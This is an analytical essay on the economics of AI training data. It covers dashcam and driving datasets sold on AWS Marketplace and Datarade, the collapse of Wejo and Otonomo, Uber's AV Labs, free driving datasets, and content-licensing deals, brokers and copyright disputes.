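The dashcam company Nexar offered a year's access to *Las Vegas, 10,000 Ground-Level Images from Feb 2020* on AWS Marketplace for $500, or 5 cents an image, with no refunds. Nexar had blurred the faces and number plates, and each image came with its time and coordinates. The listing mentions no bounding boxes or other labels, and its suggested uses include monitoring construction zones and planning road repairs. A Mechanical Turk worker would have needed $1.08 per busy street photograph to earn reasonable pay for drawing boxes. At that rate, boxes for all 10,000 images would have cost $10,800, more than 20 times the price of the images.

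Mapmakers were an early target market for this kind of data. Mapillary, which collects street-level images, put 20 datasets on the AWS exchange soon after it opened (Mapillary, 2019). One contained traffic signs that its software had detected in Arizona. Mapillary presented the datasets as a way for AWS customers to add map data to applications they already ran on AWS.

Labelled traffic scenes are also available on AWS. AWS Marketplace's *Traffic Scenes from High View Dataset for Computer Vision* describes more than 10,000 scenes from the Japanese image company PIXTA and lists the price as free, but only a small sample for checking the images by eye is free. Buyers who want the full dataset must negotiate with PIXTA, which bases the price on the amount of data and how specialised it is. PIXTA sells street-level scenes the same way in AWS Marketplace's *Traffic Scenes from Low View Dataset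 for Computer Vision*.

The seller chooses the free sample, so it may have a lower error rate than the full dataset. The zero price also makes the catalogue harder to interpret. For example, the *Egocentric Video Dataset* on AWS Marketplace is listed as free and described as containing more than 228,000 hours of first-person video, but a company seems unlikely to give all of that away.

Sellers on Datarade can leave out the price. One listing, *1.9M+ Traffic & Road Object Images*, offers photographs that people entered in online competitions, with prices on request. The seller recommends them for training self-driving cars, but the labels in the sample record are tags for a whole photograph, such as "coast", "grassland" and "road". A developer training an object detector would still have to pay for bounding boxes.

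Even the size of a dataset can be unclear. That listing's heading gives 1.9 million images, but its volume field gives 1.2 million. Datarade's *Annotated Imagery Data*, another PIXTA product, lists 100,000 images of cars in its title and "4,000+" further down. The larger number may be what PIXTA could supply and the smaller one a set it has already prepared, but a buyer would have to ask.

Driver Technologies, which makes a dashcam app, comes closer to what a self-driving developer needs. It lists 50 million miles of video on Datarade. Each record in its sample gives an object type such as "truck", a time, a pair of map coordinates and a link to the trip. This would help a developer find footage of trucks, but it doesn't show where the truck is in the picture. Datarade's *Driver Technologies Pedestrian Annotated Imagery Video Data North America and UK* offers the company's annotated video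 of pedestrians, again with pricing by quote. The company's profile, Datarade's *Driver Technologies, Inc*, says it has helped a self-driving company's model detect ambulances and other emergency vehicles. The profile doesn't name the customer or show that the deal came through Datarade.

The most detailed driving labels on AWS are free. AWS Marketplace lists Audi's *A2D2* dataset, which has 3D boxes, segmented images and segmented point clouds, and the Argoverse datasets, which include lidar recordings and tracks. Both are open data for research. A company selling ordinary street scenes has to compete with them, at least for customers whose use the free licences allow.

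Some AWS Marketplace listings offer labelling services rather than data, and the vendors use the marketplace to advertise them. *Automotive / Robotics* is an offer from the annotation company DataClap to label a customer's own camera, radar and lidar recordings. PIXTA makes a similar offer in *LiDAR annotation & labelling service for Autonomous Vehicles*. *Annotation & Labelling services for AI & Computer Vision* has a listed price of zero, and the customer arranges the work with the vendor.

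Companies also sell ready-made training sets on AWS for uses other than driving. Armstrong (2025) announced in *We're Partnering with AWS Marketplace to Bring Premium AI Training Data* that the data company Wirestock would sell several there, including sports footage, dance videos, clips of drinks being poured and 100,000 stock photographs. Buyers can purchase these directly or order a custom dataset from Wirestock. The stock-photo company Shutterstock also sells collections on subjects such as food and clothing. According to AWS's *Using Shutterstock's image datasets to train your computer vision models*, each image comes with a title and 7 to 50 keywords. The same keywords are useful both to customers searching for a picture and to those training a model, so Shutterstock doesn't have to recover the cost of keywording from AI developers alone.

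### Wejo and Otonomo

Wejo, based in Manchester, and Otonomo, based in Israel, tried to build marketplaces for data from cars. They collected telemetry, such as a car's location and speed, from car makers, converted it to a common format and resold it to customers such as insurers, traffic planners and fleet managers.

Both went public in 2021 by merging with a special purpose acquisition company, a shell that raises money from investors and then looks for a business to merge with. The valuations at that point come from Roth and Fontecchio (2023), analysts at S&P Global. The amount Otonomo raised comes from the Israeli business site CTech, and the other figures in the table come from the annual results of Wejo (2023) and Otonomo (2023).

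| | Wejo | Otonomo |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation in 2021 | $657 million | $1.4 billion |
| Raised through the merger | $193 million | $255 million |
| Revenue in 2021 | $2.6 million | $1.7 million |
| Revenue in 2022 | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |
| Operating loss in 2022 | $119.9 million | $133.2 million |
| Cash and investments at the end of 2022 | $8.6 million | $140.6 million |

Wejo had less to spend than the table suggests, because it paid out $75 million in 2021 under an agreement tied to its own shares. More than half of Otonomo's loss came from writing down assets, including the value of businesses it had bought. Excluding those write-downs and some smaller items, its loss was $55.4 million.

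Otonomo's revenue was growing quickly, but from almost nothing. The company had told investors to expect $24 million in 2022. CTech reports that most of Otonomo's third-quarter revenue came from The Floow, an insurance technology company it bought that year, so reselling car makers' data earned much less than $7.0 million.

On 3 April 2023, Wejo's chief executive called 2022 "an outstanding year operationally", and the company forecast revenue of $20 million to $30 million for 2023. Yet its cash at the end of 2022 would have lasted little more than a month at that year's average rate of spending. Wejo was counting on a merger with a second shell company to help raise over $100 million, but it declared bankruptcy in May.

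Otonomo still had money when it agreed in February 2023 to merge with Urgently, a roadside-assistance company. Otonomo's shareholders would own about a third of the combined business, according to FinTech Futures' *Otonomo and Urgently to Combine to Create Leading Mobility Services Company*. Roth and Fontecchio put the deal at $270 million, about a fifth of Otonomo's valuation two years earlier.

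### Why car data sold badly

About 13.9 million cars were sending data to Wejo at the end of 2022, but it had only 108 customers, according to Insider Monkey's *Wejo Group Limited (NASDAQ:WEJO) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript April 3, 2023* (2023). Its revenue works out to about $78,000 per customer and 60 cents per car. Roth and Fontecchio conclude that the market was much smaller than the companies had expected, and that both struggled to get beyond one-off deals.

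Incomplete coverage made Otonomo's data less useful. A Bloomberg article published by Autoblog in February 2023 gives the example of a planner in Paris who wants to know how drivers use parking spaces. The planner needs to see every parked car, but Otonomo could supply data only from the brands it had agreements with. If those brands made up a tenth of the cars in a full street with 20 spaces, the data would show an average of two cars, and the planner could not tell that street from one with only two parked cars.

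More car makers would have improved the coverage. According to the same article, though, car makers shared little data or picked out data that wasn't much use by itself, and they increasingly did the analysis in-house to build features they could charge drivers for. Ford sold some of its data through several channels, including directly to insurers. Otonomo had 24 active contracts with car makers, so signing them up was evidently easier than getting data that customers would pay for.

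Processing was expensive compared with sales. Every car maker recorded data differently, and the resellers had to clean and convert it. For each dollar of revenue in 2022, Otonomo spent 68 cents on cloud computing and 48 cents on other costs of providing the service, a total of $1.16. The total fell to 95 cents in the last quarter. At Wejo, the direct cost of providing the service was 92% of revenue.

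These costs explain only a small part of the losses. Wejo spent $117 million on technology, marketing and administration, so it would have had an operating loss of about $112 million even if serving its customers had cost nothing. Both companies had built organisations for a much larger market. Roth and Fontecchio also blame the expectations that came with going public so early.

Other companies made money from similar information by turning it into finished products. The map company TomTom had revenue of $578 million in 2022, half of it from the car industry. The engineering company Jacobs bought StreetLight, which sells traffic analysis mainly to public agencies, for $209 million. Their success suggests that a city would rather buy a traffic study than billions of location records, but it doesn't show that the raw car data was valuable, because both companies combine it with other sources.

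The failures are weak evidence about the demand for labelled driving video. Telemetry can show that a car braked hard at a junction, but not that a cyclist had pulled out in front of it. The main customers also weren't AI developers. Incomplete coverage would matter less to a developer, who can learn from one recording of that cyclist without seeing every other car in the street. AI developers also spend far more on data. Mercor's average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026 was over six times what Wejo and Otonomo together earned in the whole of 2022.

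The supply difficulties are more likely to apply to video. A car maker that was reluctant to share location data has an even stronger reason to keep the video it uses to develop its own driving system. Conversion would also be harder, because camera layouts differ between car makers. A reseller could avoid depending on car makers by collecting video from dashcams, but it would have no lidar scans and little control over where drivers mount their cameras.

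## Where driving data comes from

Self-driving developers get most of their data without a reseller. They record it with their own cars, download datasets other organisations have published, or arrange to get it from a company whose vehicles are already on the road.

| Source | Who pays for the driving | Who labels | What the developer may do with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own test cars | The developer | Its staff, an annotation company or software | Use it in products, within privacy law |
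| Its customers' cars | Mostly the customers | Mainly software | Use it in products, within privacy law and the terms customers accepted |
| A free dataset | The publisher | Usually the publisher | Whatever the licence allows, often only research |
| An outside supplier | The supplier, which may recover the cost through its price | Either side, depending on the deal | Whatever the contract allows |

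### Test cars and customers' cars

A test fleet gives the developer the most control over the sensors, streets and weather. If a driver, car and fuel together cost $50 an hour, the 100 cars in NVIDIA's 2017 estimate would drive about 200,000 hours in a working year, at a cost of $10 million. Drawing boxes in all their video would cost about $8 billion at the rates used earlier, so in ordinary traffic the driving costs far less than the labelling.

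Rare events cost far more to record than to label. If a child runs into the road once in every 1,000 hours of driving, each recording costs $50,000, while drawing boxes in 20 seconds of one camera's video costs about $43.

A company that sells cars can collect data from its customers' driving. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* puts Tesla's fleet at more than 7 million cars, generating about a billion miles of driving data a month. That is about 140 miles per car, far less than most people drive in a month, so the figure probably leaves out much of the fleet's driving. This is too much video to label by hand, but end-to-end systems can learn from the drivers' recorded paths. When a driver takes over from the software, that also marks a moment the software may have handled badly.

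### Why fleet owners rarely sell

A fleet owner would earn little from selling its recordings compared with what it could lose to a stronger competitor. Sacra estimates that Waymo's annualized revenue was $355 million in February 2026, when investors valued the company at $126 billion. A $10 million data sale would add about 3% to that revenue. But if the sale helped a competitor enough to lower Waymo's value by 0.01%, Waymo's shareholders would lose $12.6 million. The recordings would also sell for less if the buyer's cars had a different sensor layout.

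Finished driving data is sometimes sold, however. Motional, which owns nuScenes, licenses the dataset for commercial use at a price that depends on the customer's size and purpose, and buyers have to ask for a quote. The dataset covers only 5.5 hours of driving. It was recorded by the cars of nuTonomy, a start-up that later became part of Motional, and labelled by Scale AI (Robotics and Automation News, 2018).

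Recordings can also change owners when a company sells its self-driving business. Uber's former self-driving unit recorded the streets of Pittsburgh from January 2017 to February 2018. Aurora acquired the unit in January 2021 and later published the recordings. Uber now collects the same kind of data for other companies.

### What the free datasets allow

Most free datasets offer either a few hours of carefully labelled driving or a lot of driving with few human labels.

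| Dataset | Driving time | Main labels | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaSet | 14 minutes | 3D boxes and segmented point clouds | Commercial use allowed |
| Argoverse 2, sensor recordings | About 4 hours | 3D boxes and tracks | Non-commercial |
| nuScenes | 5.5 hours | 3D boxes | Non-commercial, with commercial licences for sale |
| Waymo Open, perception | About 6 hours | 3D boxes, image boxes and tracks | Non-commercial |
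| BDD100K | 1,100 hours | Boxes in 100,000 images | Research, plus commercial use by members of Berkeley's industry programmes |
| NVIDIA Physical AI, short clips | About 1,700 hours | Written explanations of driving decisions | Commercial use allowed, for autonomous vehicles only |

The total hours of video in a driving dataset can be a misleading guide to how much of it is labelled. BDD100K, from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 100,000 videos of about 40 seconds each, or about 1,100 hours, from some 50,000 trips across the United States (Crowe, 2018, *UC Berkeley open-sources BDD100K self-driving dataset*). Annotators drew boxes in about 100,000 images, one for each video. At 2 labelled frames a second, that many images would cover only 14 hours of driving.

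The Berkeley team trained a detector on labels it already had, then had people correct the boxes the detector proposed. According to the researchers, this saved 60% of the time needed to draw and adjust the boxes. The team also marked the lane in which the driver had priority separately from the lanes the car could move into. These lanes look the same in a picture, so an annotator has to work out the right of way.

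NVIDIA describes a release of 310,895 clips of 20 seconds each, all with lidar and several cameras, and about half with radar as well. The clips total 1,727 hours, more than 300 times as much driving as nuScenes. NVIDIA also reports 80,000 hours of multi-camera video. The clips alone can't account for that total, since even counting ten cameras separately would give only about 17,000 hours. A developer should therefore check which recordings include lidar before comparing the 80,000-hour figure with another dataset.

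The NVIDIA collection includes 3 million "reasoning traces", written explanations of why a car acted as it did. They suit newer driving models that learn from such text. A developer that wants a carefully checked box around every cyclist would still have to pay for that labelling.

Non-commercial terms keep several of these datasets out of products. A university group can train a detector on Waymo's recordings and publish the results, but a car maker can't put that detector in the cars it sells. Aurora also limits the Pittsburgh recordings to non-commercial academic use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same terms. These recordings come with precise records of the car's position, which help researchers test whether a vehicle can locate itself on a map but don't show where pedestrians were.

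These terms let the publisher benefit from outside research without equipping a competitor. They also preserve some demand for paid data, because a company that likes a research dataset has to get data elsewhere to build a product.

Free datasets that allow commercial use reduce what developers will pay for a seller's recordings. Suppose a developer expects $4.2 million in benefits from training on a free set, and $5 million from training on both the free set and a seller's recordings. It will pay at most $800,000 for the recordings, even if the seller spent $2 million making them. Sellers of ordinary daytime traffic recordings are most at risk. PandaSet is too small to matter much, but 1,700 hours of free lidar and video could replace much of what a seller might offer.

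Publishers can afford to give data away if it helps them sell something else. NVIDIA sells the chips on which developers train their models, and it presents the dataset alongside its own simulation and search software. Amazon helps pay for some other datasets. According to the AWS listing for Audi's A2D2, a sponsorship programme covers the cost of storing the data. A company that depends on selling footage has no such income to cover its costs.

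### Footage from dashcams

Dashcam companies can record traffic more cheaply because drivers buy the cameras for their own reasons. Driver Technologies lists 50 million miles of video on Datarade, more than any of the free datasets contains. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is about 2 million hours.

Dashcam footage lacks lidar data, so it can't replace a robotaxi's full set of recordings and is valuable mainly for its rare scenes. A developer who needs examples of mattresses falling from lorries may find some by searching 2 million hours of video, and software can estimate bounding boxes from the images. Nexar, which sold 10,000 street images for $500, now also develops tools for capturing and analysing data for self-driving companies. Its prices for ordinary images are a poor guide to what such a company would pay for footage of a hundred near-collisions.

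### Uber AV Labs

Uber is making the most visible attempt by an outside company to supply self-driving companies with driving data. In January 2026 it launched AV Labs (AV means autonomous vehicle), a team that records traffic for the robotaxi companies on its ride-hailing app. The launch statement, reproduced in *Uber launches AV Labs to collect long-tail autonomous vehicle data* (Awan, 2026), focuses on rare and messy situations that are expensive to capture.

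Uber's advantage is that passengers already pay for the driving. If a $50,000 set of sensors lasts three years on a car that works 2,500 hours a year, the sensors cost about $6.70 an hour. Recording an event that occurs once in 1,000 hours would then cost about $6,700, compared with $50,000 for the test fleet in the earlier example. Storage and processing would add to both figures.

Uber's AV Labs division started with one car, a Hyundai Ioniq 5, and no signed contracts, according to TechCrunch's *Uber launches an ‘AV Labs’ division to gather driving data*. Its engineers were still attaching the sensors and expected that getting 100 cars on the road would take a while.

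Uber also planned to use other people's vehicles. CBS News' *Uber looks to cash in on self-driving cars* reports that Uber would start with its 50,000 fleet partners, the individuals and companies that own several cars and manage the drivers. The partners would fit their cars with sensor kits that face the street and don't record passengers. Uber had more than 20 robotaxi partners at the time but declined to name those involved.

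By June the plan had grown. S&P Global's *Uber to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric SUV with sensors* says Uber intended to deploy 500 cars worldwide during 2026. The engineering company Roush would fit them with cameras, lidar and radar, and an NVIDIA computer in each car would process the recordings. The data would go to partners including Waymo, WeRide and Avride.

Hawkins, in *Uber is deploying its own self-driving cars again, just not as robotaxis*, gives a target of 2 million miles a month by the end of the year. With 500 cars, that is 4,000 miles a month each, or about 130 a day, which a busy taxi can manage. At 25 miles an hour, 100 cars could not meet the target, because each would have to drive for nearly 27 hours a day. The target therefore depends on most of the planned fleet, or on a large contribution from the fleet partners.

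If Uber met the target, it would match Driver Technologies' 50 million miles in about two years, with much better sensors. It would still collect only 0.2% of the mileage Sacra attributes to Tesla.

Zachary Greenberger, Nexar's chief executive, told CBS News that "the math is pretty brutal" for Uber, which he thinks would quickly need hundreds of thousands of sensors on vehicles to be useful. He also argues that fleet drivers are professionals and less likely than inexperienced drivers to get into the strange situations that developers want. Nexar competes with Uber for the same customers, so he has a commercial interest in making these arguments.

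His point about scale is stronger than his point about drivers. At Uber's target, an event that happens once in a million miles would turn up about twice a month, too rarely for a developer that needs hundreds of examples. But experienced drivers can also face rare events, such as a child chasing a ball into the road. For an end-to-end system that learns from the driver's path, a professional's reaction may even be the better one to copy.

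### What the partners pay and receive

Hawkins reports that Uber's partners would get the data free at first, while CBS News reports that Uber eventually plans to charge a fee. In February 2026, Uber included data collection in a wider package called Uber Autonomous Solutions, which also covers fleet management and remote assistance. Hawkins, in *Uber launches robotaxi support project to aid AV partners*, reports that these services would not be entirely free. A robotaxi company would therefore have to negotiate with Uber to find out what it would pay for the data alone.

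Partners don't receive the raw recordings, according to TechCrunch. According to the launch statement, Uber's AV Labs team searches the data for useful scenes, builds simulations and checks how driving systems perform. That is more than a dashcam company usually offers, but the statement doesn't commit Uber to drawing a box around every road user.

Labelling all the footage by hand would be too expensive. At 25 miles an hour, 2 million miles a month is 80,000 hours of driving, and drawing boxes for just one camera would cost about $620 million a month. Uber could have people label 1% of the footage for about $6.2 million a month and leave the rest to software. Uber already sells labelling separately, and its *How Scalable 3D Sensor Fusion Labeling Powers the Next Wave* advertises the service to car makers and self-driving developers. A partner might therefore get recordings from one part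 of Uber and pay another part to annotate them.

There is much less evidence of what the data service has delivered than of what Uber plans for it. In Uber's *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), published in May, chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi said that the service had "scaled quickly" and combined sensor recordings with Uber's own trip data, but he gave no number of cars, customers or hours. In August he named faster data collection as one of Uber's goals for the following year, according to Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Both statements are consistent with the service being in operation, but neither shows that partners have used it to train better models.

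Uber's sensor kit won't match every partner's, but a company with a different layout could still use a recording to recreate a dangerous moment in a simulator, with its own sensors in place of Uber's.

### What Uber gains

Uber can profit from the data even if nobody pays for it. Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Autonomous Vehicles Spotlight* (2026) predicts that self-driving technology will become a commodity and that the platform connecting cars with riders will then capture much of the value. Uber is better off with ten robotaxi companies of similar quality than with one that is far ahead, because a single leader could demand a larger share of each fare or leave for its own app. Supplying data to the companies that lag behind could help them catch up.

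Khosrowshahi said in August that daily trips per robotaxi on Uber are often in the mid-20s to low 30s. At 25 trips a day, a car makes about 9,100 a year. If Uber kept $2 from each trip and its data let a partner put 1,000 cars on the road a year sooner, Uber would earn about $18 million from those cars that year without charging for the recordings.

Uber also buys shares in some of its partners, as part of a plan to invest about $10 billion in autonomous vehicles over several years. Its finance chief said these investments give Uber priority when the partners launch their services. Data that improves a partner's software could also raise the value of Uber's stake.

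Uber's lobbying serves the same interest. *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app* (Popa, 2026) describes a campaign in Washington, DC and New Jersey for rules that would make driverless cars share a platform with human drivers. Such rules would make it harder for a robotaxi company to take Uber's data and then reach riders without Uber.

The partners have reason to be careful, because their requests for data can reveal weaknesses, as orders to an annotation company do, and Uber decides which robotaxis to fund and promote. Uber is a less direct competitor to them than Meta was to Scale AI's customers, since it no longer develops its own driving software. But Fortune (2026) reports that Uber has moved towards deploying its own robotaxis again, including up to 20,000 Lucid cars with software from Nuro. Those will compete for passengers with its other partners' cars.

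Through AV Labs, Uber acts as a single supplier with a strategic motive, not as a marketplace. Uber chooses what to record, whom to supply and what to ask in return. It also resembles a data broker because it gathers recordings from fleet partners, but those partners don't set prices or make offers to robotaxi companies themselves. A delivery firm can't list its archive of dashcam video with AV Labs, and a developer with no plans to put cars on Uber's app has no posted offer to accept.

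## Private licensing deals and the brokers who arrange them

A delivery firm that can't list its dashcam archive with Uber could try to license it privately, as publishers, photo libraries and video makers have done with their own material. Two groups of researchers have collected the publicly known deals, but neither group's printed table includes one for driving footage. A fleet owner therefore has to judge its chances from the prices of books, photographs and YouTube videos.

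### Two lists of deals

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas counted 78 deals from 2020 to 2025, using company announcements, financial filings and press reports, and published the details of 24. Jia and colleagues found 73, the earliest from 2016, and published them all. The collections overlap, since both include OpenAI's licence for News Corp's articles and Google's for Reddit's posts, so adding the totals would count many deals twice.

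Both collections miss deals that the parties kept secret. Jia and colleagues warn that their collection also over-represents large, English-language and American agreements. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) cites a much higher count from the British research centre CREATe, about 280 licensing deals by April 2026.

Some entries aren't licences. Four of the 73 are lawsuits, including The New York Times's suit against OpenAI. The 24 that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas print include Meta's purchase of a stake in Scale AI and Salesforce's $8 billion purchase of the software company Informatica. The two teams also give different figures for the same sellers. For Tempus, which licenses anonymised patient records, Jia and colleagues list $72.8 million, while Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list $200 million over three years.

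Researchers on both teams work for companies with an interest in data markets, so they have a commercial reason to argue that data needs a better market. Luis Oala, co-lead author with Jia, is at Brickroad, which hosts an online version of their table. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas are at Open Data Labs. However, both tables cite public sources that readers can check.

### What developers pay

Developers pay either a price per item or a flat fee for access to a whole collection. These are some of the prices that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report:

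| Material | Price |
|---|---|
| Books from HarperCollins | $5,000 a title, half of it for the author |
| Stock images from Freepik | 2 to 4 cents each |
| Songs by independent musicians | €0.30 to €2 each |
| Unpublished video | $1 to $4 a minute |
| Dotdash Meredith's magazines, to OpenAI | At least $16 million a year |
| The New York Times, to Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Reddit's posts, to Google | About $60 million a year |
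| News Corp's newspapers, to OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years |

Freepik licensed about 200 million images for roughly $6 million, or 3 cents each. That is slightly less than 3.6 cents, the lowest price AWS allowed for having one worker draw boxes in an image.

The price of video depends more on the technical quality of the recording than on what happens in it. According to The Decoder, ordinary unused clips from YouTube and TikTok creators earn $1 to $2 a minute, and developers pay more for high-resolution footage, drone shots and 3D animation. The singer Peter Hollens, who licenses his old recordings, says in *The AI boom is turning old content into cash cows for creators* (Jones, 2025) that his worst takes earn as much as his best.

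Flat fees are harder to compare. News Corp's payment works out to about $50 million a year, less than Reddit's, but part of it is credit for using OpenAI's models. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that such credits tie the seller to the buyer, because a publisher that builds its products on OpenAI's models will find it expensive to switch.

### Few buyers and few published amounts

OpenAI is the buyer in 24 of the 73 entries collected by Jia and colleagues, or 22 of 69 without the lawsuits, which is almost a third either way. Google is the buyer in six and the AI search company Perplexity in three, while in eight the buyer is unknown. An owner who can't agree terms with OpenAI therefore has few other large buyers to try.

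The owner also has little idea what price to ask, because 57 of the 73 entries give no amount. The other 16 add up to $677.3 million, and the News Corp deal accounts for 37% of that. The total is a rough guide to the size of the trade, since it counts five years of payments to News Corp but only one year of payments to Reddit. For comparison, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026.

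Most of the licence money goes to whoever controls the collection. Jia and colleagues found only six deals that share revenue with the people who made the material. The HarperCollins deal, which pays the author $2,500 a book, is the only one of the six with a public amount. In the smaller table by Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 7 of 24 deals pay the original creators.

The count of six revenue-sharing deals is probably too low. Jia and colleagues record no revenue sharing at the French newspaper Le Monde, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that its journalists get 25% of the AI revenue, which they won through their union. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also mention a royalty fund in the deals made by Shutterstock, whose contributors supply its photographs. Even so, most creators get nothing. Reddit's users, for example, get none of the money Google pays for their posts.

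A developer won't negotiate with millions of individual creators, so owners of large collections can leave them out of deals. Google owns YouTube, so it doesn't need to negotiate for the videos there. Jones reports that Google trains its video model Veo 3 on them, and that creators get no direct payment and can't opt out.

YouTube lets creators decide whether other companies may train on their videos. YouTube's *Your content & third-party training* explains that a creator can allow all of the listed companies or only some. The setting works as a list of willing sellers without prices. It guarantees no payment, and any company that wants to pay has to contact the creator and negotiate. The talent manager Reed Duchscher told Jones that he had raised the setting with about 50 creators and managers and none were interested.

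### What a broker does

A broker reduces the number of negotiations. If 100 video owners each dealt directly with the same 10 developers, they would need 1,000 contracts. Through one broker, they would need only 110, one for each owner and each developer.

The broker first has to establish what an owner can license. A television company may own a film but not the songs in it, and its contracts with the actors may not mention AI. According to Luminate's *Protege Media Is Licensing Video to Train AI* (2025), the broker Protege's contracts bar developers from training on music licensed for a film and from letting their models reproduce the actors' faces or voices. Buyers have reason to pay for such checks. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 public datasets in which over 70% lacked licence information and more than half of the stated licences were wrong.

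Next, the broker prepares the files. The Publish Press reports that Troveo, a broker specialising in video, cuts recordings into clips, dubs them and annotates them. Buyers often prefer raw footage to a finished programme. According to Luminate, an uncut recording shows a longer stretch of events and is closer to real life.

The broker also negotiates how long the developer can use the material. AI companies at first asked Protege for permanent licences, which media owners refused. Protege has since obtained licences that let a developer use the footage only during an agreed training period. The developer can keep the models it has already trained, but would need a new licence to train another on the same footage.

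Protege's buyers have nearly always paid a flat fee in advance. By December 2025, however, Protege had made one deal in which the owner's pay depends on an algorithm's estimate of how much the footage contributes to the model's output. This is closer to the research designs that pay sellers for their contribution to a model, but the algorithm measures the contribution after the sale, so it doesn't help a buyer choose data.

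Intermediaries take widely different shares of the fee. According to gen-ai.news' *Worried About AI Training on Your Videos?* (2026), the new video-hosting platform Sinima lets creators keep 85% of the fee. Streaming Media's *Litigating and Monetizing Content Licensing to LLMs* reports that the documentary channel CuriosityStream shares half of its AI fees with the owners of 1.7 million hours of video that it distributes. An owner may still earn more from CuriosityStream, which already has AI customers, than from a new platform that has to find them.

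### Human Native, Protege and Troveo

Three brokers show how far this business had developed by late 2026.

| | Human Native | Protege | Troveo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Multimedia content | Health data, film and television | Mainly video |
| Money for owners | Unknown | "Tens of millions" of dollars by August 2025 | Over $20 million by May 2026 |
| Broker's share | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
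| Latest known position | Bought by Cloudflare in January 2026 | Raised $30 million in January 2026 | Expanded beyond video in May 2026 |

Human Native launched in Britain in 2024 as a marketplace connecting creators with AI developers. Allen and Smith write in *Human Native is joining Cloudflare* that its technology made disorganised content searchable and ready to license. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites and wants to help their owners charge AI companies for content, later bought the company. *Cloudflare buys Human Native to reshape AI data deals* (DataCenterNews US, 2026) notes that Cloudflare did not disclose the price. Without that price or any sales figures, the purchase is poor evidence of whether the marketplace was succeeding or failing.

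Protege grew by signing up large data owners. In August 2025, it reported more than 100 data partners in healthcare and media. One partner, a large European broadcaster, earned over $1 million in six months, according to BriefGlance's *Protege Scores $30M From a16z to Fuel AI's Real-World Data Engine* (2026). Simplify reports that Protege also bought Calliope Networks, a competing video broker. The January funding round brought the total Protege had raised to $65 million. Investors evidently expect growth, but the broadcaster is one favourable example and is little evidence of what a typical partner earns.

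Troveo had paid creators more than $5 million by early 2025. Salivio (2026), in *Troveo expands AI data platform into five categories*, puts the total at over $20 million in May 2026, when the company had more than 8 million hours of video. That is a rough average of about $2.50 for each hour in its library.

Some creators have done much better than that average. Hollens earned $33,000 in a year by licensing 1,000 hours through Troveo, or $33 an hour, and he can license the same videos again to other developers. A handful of creators have earned more than $1 million each. But one creator who joined in June 2025 had earned nothing by the end of October. At Hollens' rate, $20 million would pay for about 600,000 hours, less than 8% of Troveo's library. Most of the library has therefore probably never been licensed, or has been licensed for very little.

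Hollens' $33 is also well below the $60 to $240 an hour that developers reportedly pay. If the buyer of his videos paid $60, Troveo kept 45%. Troveo may instead have given the buyer a bulk discount and kept less.

Tubefilter (2025) reports larger numbers for RHEI, a Canadian company that also licenses creators' videos. RHEI said that it had signed $55 million of deals by April 2025 and that creators could earn up to $100 an hour. The $55 million is the value of the signed deals, not the amount paid to creators.

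New intermediaries keep appearing. SignSplit launched in October 2026 with $400 million and a plan to pay people for their contributions to AI (Wheatley, 2026, *Signed data pioneer SignSplit launches with $400M to help everyone get paid*). Troveo now offers audio, text, gameplay, records of office work and first-person recordings for training robots.

### An hour of footage and an hour of labelling

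At $1 to $4 a minute, licensing an hour of video costs $60 to $240. Drawing boxes by hand on an hour of driving video from one camera costs about $7,800 in the earlier example, or 33 to 130 times as much.

A creator's cooking video can't replace a recording from a car with several synchronised cameras and a lidar. The creator also made the video for another purpose and can license it many times, so the fee doesn't have to cover the cost of filming, whereas the $7,800 pays for new work that one buyer ordered. Many buyers of creators' footage are training models to generate video, which doesn't require a box around every object.

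Still, the gap suggests that labelling accounts for nearly all of the cost of common scenes with hand-drawn labels, which agrees with the earlier estimate for test cars. The footage may cost more than the labelling for rare scenes, or for a developer that relies on automatic labelling.

These prices give the delivery firm with 10,000 hours of dashcam video a wide range of estimates:

| Basis | Price per hour | Value of 10,000 hours |
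|---|---|---|
| Reported prices for unpublished video | $60 to $240 | $600,000 to $2.4 million |
| What Hollens earned | $33 | $330,000 |
| Troveo's payments, spread over its whole library | $2.50 | $25,000 |

At the bottom of that range, a $20,000 legal review would use up most of the money. The firm would also be unwise to add hand-drawn boxes before it had a buyer, because it would need 33 sales at $240 an hour to recover their cost.

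Sinima values eligible footage at $4,000 to $7,500 an hour, at least 16 times the highest reported price of $240. This is the platform's own estimate, not a record of sales, and Sinima needs to attract creators.

### Copyright and the demand for licences

Luminate reports that developers still get far more data by scraping, or copying material from the internet without permission or payment. In the United States, they defend this as fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts decide case by case and consider, among other factors, whether the copying harms the market for the original.

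Brokers expect lawsuits to bring them customers. Jurcys and Fenwick cite a count of 97 American copyright suits against AI companies by late March 2026. Dave Davis, chief content officer of Protege's media business, told Luminate that Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors would push other developers towards licensing. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026.

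Anthropic copied books first and settled later for about $3,000 each, less than the $5,000 that HarperCollins charged for a licence. But the settlement also required Anthropic to delete the files, and a developer that loses at trial could owe far more.

Music provides the clearest evidence that lawsuits can lead to licences. Warner Music settled its lawsuits against Suno and Udio, whose models generate songs, and signed licensing agreements with both. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) describes several deals that began this way. OpenAI's deals with newspapers are less clear evidence because they might also reflect a wish for fresh articles or good relations with publishers.

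Court rulings could also remove the need for many licences. In June 2025, the judge in the authors' case against Anthropic ruled that training on books was fair use, although keeping a library of pirated copies was not. If other courts agree, a developer could buy a book for perhaps $30 and scan it, and few developers would pay $5,000 for a licence. According to Jurcys and Fenwick, the White House also treated training on copyrighted work as fair use in its March 2026 recommendations, but it left the question to the courts and suggested that Congress look at voluntary licensing.

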